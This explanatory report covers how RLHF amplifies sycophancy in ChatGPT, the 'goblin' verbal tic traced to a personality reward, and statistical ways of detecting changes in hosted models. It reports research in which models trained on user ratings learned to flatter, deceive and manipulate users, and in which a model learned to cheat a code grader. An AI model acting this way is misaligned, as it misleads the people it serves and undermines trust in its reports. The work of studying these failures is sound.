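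| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 1.4 |

The honest answer wins without the ratings and still wins at a weight of 0.4. Above 0.6, the flattering answer wins.

The model's behaviour can change before the winner does. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with an idealised formula:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

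Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after this training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. If the two invented answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 10, the model flatters the user 5% of the time without the ratings, 27% when the ratings have a weight of 0.4, and 88% when they have a weight of 1.

Suppose another change, such as one to memory, adds 0.15 to the flattering answer's reward. On its own, this change makes the model flatter 18% of the time. Combined with a rating weight of 0.4, it makes the model flatter 62% of the time. The model would usually answer honestly if each change were tested separately, but would usually flatter with both.

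The release, the flattery and the rollback are public facts, but the explanation comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company never published the relative weight of the changes or the results of the obvious test, which is to train versions that each leave out one change and compare them. It also did not explain how fresher data could make a model more agreeable.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report a simpler explanation, which is that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports what OpenAI said about ratings, though it also comes from inside the company.

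### Why ratings favour agreement

A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer at the time, but the user often cannot tell whether the answer is right. The user has usually written the prompt too, and so shares any mistaken belief in it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent people, but they did not test this.

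Researchers tested publicly available reward models, which are programs trained on human preferences to score answers. For each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher for the rest. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on the first group of prompts and reduced it on the second.

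Human choices show a similar but weaker pattern. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from different models. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with ties in the rest. Some of this preference is harmless, because users are sometimes right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap grew to 23.4 percentage points. In another dataset, with annotators from five countries, the gap was −2.3 points. How a developer collects ratings therefore matters a lot. Even sensible preferences can mislead a model if most users in the data are right, because it may learn that agreement earns a reward even when the user is wrong.

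*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., November 2024) had already shown that models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate and deceive users. The experiment trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error. In therapy conversations, it learned to give inappropriate advice to vulnerable users, even when they were only 2% of users, while still advising the others appropriately. Real users may rate answers differently, so the experiment is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it will.

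Replacing users with an automated judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose grading criteria either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

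### Why the checks missed it

The results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before the release. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, whereas flattery harms people making ordinary requests.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it each day. But an A/B test that counts thumbs-ups measures nearly the same thing as a reward based on thumbs-ups, so a model that has learned to please users should pass it whether it pleases them with better answers or with flattery.

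Return visits are not an independent check on sycophancy either, because sycophantic answers may encourage them. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who received sycophantic answers were more likely to say they would use the model again and less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour.

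The best warning came from people who talked to the model. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. But according to three employees cited by the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' doubts, which the company later called the wrong decision.

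A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, but it might not have been enough. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than the original model on a standard sycophancy test. Reading conversations can also miss a rare problem. If a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

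### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some early versions, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can see the announcements but cannot easily check how the company makes its release decisions.

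The largest technical change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

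These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the test and did not publish a score for the version it had withdrawn in April. Training against a sycophancy score also makes a good result on a similar score less informative. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the reduction in blatant flattery but worries that this method could eventually teach models to flatter in ways that people don't notice. Any new reward can also have side effects. For example, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to a reward used in training.

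Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI updated GPT-5 again in October 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance.

OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. That month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

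### Measuring sycophancy

Sycophancy tests differ in what they count as a failure. ELEPHANT, a public benchmark, measures whether a model protects a user's self-image too much. It includes 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the poster in all 2,000 cases. GPT-4o checks whether each answer validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. Another part uses pairs of posts that tell the same story from opposite sides, and a model fails if it tells both people that they did nothing wrong.

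In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran ELEPHANT on three small open models after each stage of training. The table gives the average percentage of sycophantic answers on four of ELEPHANT's measures.

| Model | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
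| Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the increase came before preference training, so human preferences cannot be the only source of sycophancy. Ratings could still have been a cause of the April incident, because none of these models was rewarded for thumbs-ups from a live product. Yang and colleagues also point out that other models wrote much of the fine-tuning text. Those models had already gone through preference training and could have passed on habits they learned from it.

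Other tests produced different patterns. In SycEval, a user disputes a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question, and the model fails if it switches to a wrong one. All three models failed less often at the end of training than before post-training. Olmo's failure rate fell from 78.4% to 67.9%. But on a test of agreement with users' opinions, Olmo's rate rose from 71.6% to 93.5%, with the largest increase during reinforcement learning after the preference stage. A developer who used only one of these tests could conclude that post-training had made Olmo more sycophantic or less, depending on the test.

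Agreeing with a user is sometimes correct, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 prompts labelled in advance by whether the user's claim is valid. An automated grader counts agreement as a failure only when the claim needed correcting. Its decisions matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

In a test of 14 models using SycoDrift, placing a profile of the user directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, while long passages of unrelated analytical text slightly lowered it. In 2025, OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The newer result suggests that developers should test models with the profiles and memories that real users will have, because tests on isolated prompts would miss this increase.

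## The word "goblin" in ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

A poorly designed reward can also change a model's vocabulary. In late 2025 and early 2026, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traced much of the habit to a reward used to train one optional personality. The habit was mostly harmless, but it lasted through several model releases before OpenAI found this cause.

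### From user complaints to a reward

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was alarmed by the increases at the time.

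GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise in March 2026, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it broke the counts down by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's tone. The system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing the mentions per response under Nerdy by those everywhere else gives

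$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

so the word was about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy.

A playful prompt could explain some of this gap, but not the growth from one version to the next. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

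Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that the reward only favours tasks in which goblins are common, such as fantasy stories. It does not show that the word itself earned the reward, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word affected the score, but OpenAI does not report such a test. OpenAI also does not explain why the reward favoured creatures.

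As in the sycophancy example, a small preference in a reward can have a large effect. The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but when OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without that prompt, it found that mentions grew by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions. Even with similar relative growth, the rates can be very different. For example, if the word went from 10 to 40 uses per 1,000 answers with the prompt, it might go from 0.1 to 0.4 without it.

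Finally, OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5, which was already in training, and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### How reused answers keep a habit going

Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop that starts when a reward favours a playful style and some of the high-scoring answers happen to contain a distinctive word. The model then uses the word more often in the answers it produces during training. Some of those answers go into the supervised fine-tuning data, and the model trained on them uses the word even more readily.

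A simple calculation shows when this loop makes a habit grow. Let $h$ be the word's rate in text from other sources, $a$ the share of fine-tuning examples that come from the previous model, and $m$ the factor by which the reward multiplies the rate. If each model matches its fine-tuning data before the reward acts on it, the rate in generation $t+1$ is

$$r_{t+1} = m\left[a\,r_t + (1-a)h\right]$$

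The table uses invented values and shows the rate as a multiple of $h$. The starting model uses the word at the normal rate.

| Reused share | Reward factor | First model | Second | Third | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 40% | 3 | 3 | 5.4 | 8.3 | Keeps growing |
| 40% | 3 for the first model, then 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 |

While the word is rare, its rate keeps growing if $ma$ is greater than 1. In the last row, the developer removes the reward after the first model, and the habit fades over several generations. Reuse alone preserves part of a habit but does not strengthen it, as long as the developer picks answers without regard to the word.

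Reusing answers for fine-tuning can still spread the word from one setting to another. If 1% of the fine-tuning examples were Nerdy answers, and "goblin" was 78 times as frequent in them as in the other examples, the word would be 77% more common in the full dataset than in those other examples. A model trained on the Nerdy answers without the Nerdy prompt would learn to use the word in ordinary conversation. OpenAI does not say how many of the reused answers came from Nerdy, or whether it kept the prompt attached to them.

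### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI's measurements showed that the reward favoured creature words, that use of these words grew by a similar proportion without the Nerdy prompt, and that the words appeared in the fine-tuning data. OpenAI inferred that the habit had spread beyond Nerdy training and that reusing the model's answers as training data had amplified it. This is plausible, but the company reports no experiment comparing copies of the model trained with and without the creature answers. The blogger Bogdanovici also points out that OpenAI left out absolute rates, confidence intervals, and how much each cause contributed.

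One of OpenAI's charts, as reported by PC Gamer, shows that mentions of "goblin" rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These changes are far from the equal relative growth in OpenAI's other comparison. Both can be right, because the chart compares two finished models in real conversations, while the other comparison followed training. But the chart suggests that the word spread mainly to personalities with a tone similar to Nerdy's, and that something else in the training or the prompts limited it elsewhere.

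Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, reports a nearly 40-fold rise for ChatGPT as a whole, but that number matches the rise under the Nerdy personality alone. The overall rise would have been about 4.5-fold if Nerdy's share of responses had stayed the same and all other responses had shown the default personality's 64% rise.

The habit is also older than GPT-5.1. *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), by the language blogger Ace Linguist, reports a "gremlin" from GPT-4o in the blogger's own chats on 23 November 2024, and a "goblin" on 27 March 2025. The blogger suspects training data from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins, but has no evidence about the training mix. OpenAI accepts that the pattern may have started earlier. An earlier start fits its explanation, since reinforcement learning can only reward a word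 that the model already uses now and then. The Nerdy reward therefore probably amplified the habit rather than creating it.

### An independent experiment with goblins

Outside researchers have tested how far such a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on answers that always included the word "goblin". In each run, they used the same system prompt for every training example, then tested the model with other prompts.

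When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to the other prompts: Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers with the training prompt and in 50.5% on average with the others. When the training prompt was "Playful Mentor", which resembles Nerdy, the habit hardly spread, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with that prompt than with the others.

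Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the character that a model adopts without special instructions and that also influences its other roles. Training on a role close to this persona changes behaviour everywhere, while training on a distant role mostly changes that role. They measured distance by comparing the model's average internal activations under each prompt. Across 15 training prompts and four habits, the habits spread less when the distance was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

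On this account, rewarding goblins under Nerdy alone might not have been enough to put them in ordinary answers. But after the researchers taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, sycophancy they later taught it under other prompts spread more. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the other prompts fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. When a company trains one model in many stages, behaviours may therefore spread more than a single-stage experiment would suggest.

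The goblin models, though, learned from examples rather than from a reward. In a separate experiment, a Qwen model learned through reinforcement learning to cheat an automatic grader of computer code. It was trained with a programmer's prompt, but it cheated at similar rates, between 42% and 55%, with every prompt the researchers tried, including one that forbade cheating. A rewarded habit can spread beyond its training prompt without any reuse of answers, so it is unclear how much reuse mattered at OpenAI.

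### What the remedies could and could not do

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of "goblin" dropped in GPT-5.4, the model then in use. If Nerdy's users had switched to other settings and seen the word at the average rate for everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. Retiring the personality works immediately because it removes a prompt, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It also takes away a style that some users had chosen.

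OpenAI then removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Removing the reward stops the pressure on future models but does not undo what an existing model has learned. A filter can catch every word on its list, but it may discard useful answers about folklore or wildlife, and it will miss a tic that nobody has listed. Bogdanovici expects that a model without goblins would develop another marker of personality. This is a guess, but if the reward favoured playfulness in general, the remaining answers could contain other signs of it. The experiments on hidden traits are another reason for caution, although nobody seems to have tested whether training on answers that never mention goblins can pass on a preference for them.

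These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tested the model in Codex, they immediately noticed its frequent mentions of goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

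An instruction needs no new training, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still has the habit when the instruction is not in the prompt. OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the ban. It did not publish how often the model mentions goblins with and without the instruction, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works. The ban also revealed the problem. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the AI commentator Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that developers keep such prompts as short as possible, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the ban.

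Zhao and colleagues tested another remedy, called replay, in which they mixed the goblin examples with answers the original model had given without a system prompt. Llama then mentioned goblins 64.7% of the time with the training prompt but only 5.4% of the time with the other prompts. OpenAI could in principle use replay to keep a playful personality without changing the rest of the product. It would first need a version of the model without the goblin habit, because replay preserves whatever the original model does.

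### GPT-5.5 and later models

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but its answers mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's did, even when Nerdy answers were excluded. Retiring the Nerdy prompt had therefore not solved the problem. The increase is consistent with creature words in the fine-tuning data spreading the habit, but it could also come from rewards still in use when GPT-5.5's training began.

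Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed research, company documents and user reports up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the latest models. OpenAI's material on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two models from September, addresses stock terms and awkward phrasing through side-by-side examples. These show what the company was aiming for but not how often the models use particular words, so it is unclear whether they still overuse "goblin".

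### Counting words by version and segment

A test of mathematics or coding will not catch this kind of change, since an answer can be correct and still contain a goblin. Counting words will. Wu and colleagues define the incidence of a pattern as the share of responses that contain it at least once:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{the pattern occurs in response } i\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, and the term in the sum is 1 if response $i$ contains the pattern and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by 1,000 gives the number of responses per thousand that contain the pattern. Each response counts at most once, so a single long story about goblins can't dominate the result. Longer responses are still more likely to contain any given word, so a developer should also compare response lengths.

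The developer should calculate this number separately for each version and each segment of the product, such as a personality, language or type of task. If a word starts out equally common everywhere and then triples in frequency only in a segment with 2.5% of responses, its overall rate rises by just 5%, which is easy to dismiss. The breakdown by personality also led OpenAI to the Nerdy reward.

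Counts from live conversations can mislead because users' requests change too. If a comparison spans Halloween, the word "goblin" could become more frequent just because people asked for goblins. Running both versions of the model on the same prompts avoids this, provided that the prompts include enough casual conversation. Ace Linguist never saw the word in Codex and suspects this was because the requests had an authoritative tone.

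Someone also has to choose which words to count. OpenAI counted goblins in November because one employee happened to notice them. A list of creatures would not have revealed the increase in swearing described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*. Comparing every word, and preferably every short phrase, avoids having to choose, but chance alone will make some appear to have changed.

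### Correcting for many words

Suppose that "goblin" occurs in 0.2 of every 1,000 responses from the old version and that its rate rises by 175%, to 0.55. With $n$ responses from each version, a standard test divides the difference between the two rates by its expected random variation:

$$z = \frac{p_1-p_0}{\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the old and new rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. With 100,000 responses from each version, the word occurs in 20 old responses and 55 new ones, and $z$ is about 4.0. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 19,000 tests. That is strong evidence for a word chosen in advance. But an analyst who compares 20,000 words should expect about one of them to differ this much even if the model has not changed.

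The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 20,000 words, each word's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed, must be 0.0000025 or less. This requires a $z$ of about 4.7, which "goblin" would reach on average with about 136,000 responses per version. Testing every word therefore needs only about a third more data in this example. Splitting the responses into six personalities raises the number of tests to 120,000 and the required $z$ to about 5.1, and leaves fewer responses for each test.

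Bonferroni is strict, and an analyst who plans to check each flagged word by hand may accept a few mistakes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and flags the first $k$ words. With $q = 0.05$, on average no more than 5% of the flagged words should be false alarms. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones.

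The table gives an invented example with 20,000 words. All words below rank 6 also miss their limits. Probabilities are per million.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged by Bonferroni | Flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 12 | 12.5 | No | Yes |
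| 6 | 90 | 15 | No | No |

The fourth word misses its own limit, but the procedure still flags it because the fifth word meets the limit for rank 5.

Wu and colleagues also recommend finding suspicious words in one sample and testing them in another. If the first sample suggests 20 words, the Bonferroni limit in the second is $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. They advise treating each conversation as a unit when estimating uncertainty. Replies from the same conversation, such as fifty in one fantasy game, are not independent evidence of a habit.

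A large company also has the opposite problem. With hundreds of millions of responses, even a 1% change in the frequency of a common word will be statistically significant on any of these tests. Analysts then need to rank words by the size of the change and read examples, as OpenAI must have done to find that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Checking many rewards can also turn up a false cause by chance. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets or rewards it audited. Its figure of 76.2% could mean 16 datasets out of 21. If a reward were equally likely to favour or disfavour creature words in each dataset, it would favour them in at least 16 of the 21 datasets 1.3% of the time. Among 20 such rewards, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%. The evidence against the Nerdy reward is stronger than that, because the breakdown by personality had already pointed to Nerdy before the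 audit.

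## Detecting changes in a hosted model from outside

OpenAI traced the goblins using its own logs, reward scores and training data, which its customers don't have. Customers send prompts to an endpoint, the network address through which a provider serves a model, and get answers back. To find out whether the model has changed, they have to compare new answers with old ones and decide whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

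### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In mid-2023, OpenAI offered developers two dated versions of GPT-4, from March and June. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked both versions the same questions. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version only 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

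Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". They also pointed out that the June version added text around its code, and that the original researchers counted such answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

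Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and rescored the code after removing the extra text. The table shows the revised GPT-4 results in percent.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, asked to think step by step | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Prime or composite, asked for the answer only | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Code that runs as submitted | 52 | 10 |
| Code that runs once the extra text is removed | 52 | 70 |
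| Opinion questions answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Medical exam questions answered correctly | 86.6 | 82.4 |

The code results support the objection. The June version wrote programs that were at least as good, but it had started to put formatting marks around them.

The prime-number results are less clear. The June version called almost 99% of the numbers composite, so its 51% accuracy is about what it would have scored by always giving the same answer. The March version did much better. Narayanan and Kapoor found that it was guessing too, but they had left out composite numbers with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in the range. When the March version wrote out its steps, it could identify 16,450 as composite because it ends in 0. Given the same prompt, the June version skipped the steps, and its answers averaged 3.9 characters instead of 638. It had stopped using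 a helpful method, but it may still have been able to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to the stages of training. A model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, which developers rarely repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it changes which abilities a given prompt brings out. They also acknowledge that this explanation doesn't help a customer whose software has stopped working. A program that runs the model's code directly will fail on the formatting marks, even if the code is good.

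OpenAI had labelled these two versions with different dates, so customers could tell that they were different. A change is harder to detect when the endpoint's name stays the same.

### Comparing samples of whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare an endpoint's current answers to a set of prompts with answers to the same prompts from a reference. The reference could be, for example, the same endpoint last month or a copy of the model that the auditor runs. The test measures how far apart the two samples of answers are and how often chance alone would separate them that much.

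The distance depends on a simple measure of similarity, $k$, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are two reference answers to a prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ are two answers from the endpoint, the distance is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

This quantity's full name is the squared maximum mean discrepancy. It is large when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source.

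Suppose that answers are one token long, and that the reference says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the endpoint says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two endpoint answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.56. The distance is $0.68 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.08$. This equals $0.2^2 + 0.2^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the tokens' frequencies. For longer answers, the same sum runs over every position:

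$$D = \sum_{i}\sum_{v}\left[P_i(v)-Q_i(v)\right]^2$$

where $P_i(v)$ and $Q_i(v)$ are the frequencies of token $v$ at position $i$ in the two sources. The formula shows a weakness of the method. If a change affects only which tokens occur together and leaves the frequencies at each position the same, the distance is zero.

Two samples from an unchanged model will still differ a little, and a permutation test estimates how much. The auditor mixes the two samples, splits them at random into two new groups of the same size, and recalculates the distance. After repeating this, say, 1,000 times, the p-value is the fraction of splits with a distance at least as large as the original. If only 3 of the 1,000 reach it, the p-value is 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

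Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered themselves. They used sets of 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and compared the first 50 tokens of about ten answers per prompt. Some models were quantised, meaning their weights had fewer digits. Others carried a watermark, a slight bias in the choice of tokens that lets the provider recognise its text later. The median power, the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%.

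The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. It did so even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts had nothing to do with code.

In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 each. Eleven endpoints gave answers that were distributed differently from those of the weights Meta had released. Some of these were further from Meta's version than a completely different model would have been.

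*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an independent check, however, found that the test's power for smaller quantised models was always below 20% and usually about 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate at the usual 5% level. It also found quite large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider. The method's sensitivity therefore seems to depend a lot on the model and the kind of change. An auditor should first measure the distance between two samples from a source known to be unchanged.

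### Tracking log probabilities

An auditor can learn little about a model's probabilities from one sampled answer. If the probability of a token falls from 70% to 69%, an auditor who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 33,000 answers from each version for a good chance of noticing. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Here the log probability would fall from −0.357 to −0.371, and the auditor could detect the change with one request to each version if the numbers were exact.

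They are not quite exact. When GPT-4.1 received the same one-letter prompt repeatedly over two weeks, its log probabilities fluctuated around an average. Servers process many customers' requests together and send successive requests to different machines, which slightly changes the rounding. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore compare averages:

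1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat this to get two sets of results, such as ten from last week and ten from today.
3. If a token is missing from one result, give it the lowest log probability in that result, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each set and calculate the average difference between the sets.
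5. Run a permutation test on the pooled results.

The statistic in the fourth step is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)}-\bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two sets. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 last week and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.4 today, the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and $S$ is 0.2.

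Chauvin and colleagues compared this method with two others on 290 altered copies of five small models. The alterations included fine-tuning, adding random noise to the weights and removing some weights. The detection score in the table is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for a year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

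| Method | Detection score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Whole answers, as in model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two scores overlap, so the main advantage of log probabilities over the algebra test is their lower price. For the smallest changes, however, log probabilities were clearly better. They reliably revealed the removal of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra test worked only once one in 16 had been removed, and comparing whole answers worked only once half had. Log probabilities could also reveal a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, the cheaper kind of fine-tuning used in many of the owl experiments, because it changes the weights much less.

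Judging by the token counts, these costs are for one answer per prompt per hour. At that rate, which costs $0.14 a year, it takes ten hours to collect ten new answers to compare with ten old ones. Collecting all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, and the other methods would also become ten times as expensive.

The method works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. Providers can also make the method harder to use by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, but not when accessed through its own service.

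### 189 endpoints watched every hour

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each group of 24 results with the previous 24, and suspected a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. A statistic of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a typical factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

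| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Years of tracking, all endpoints together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
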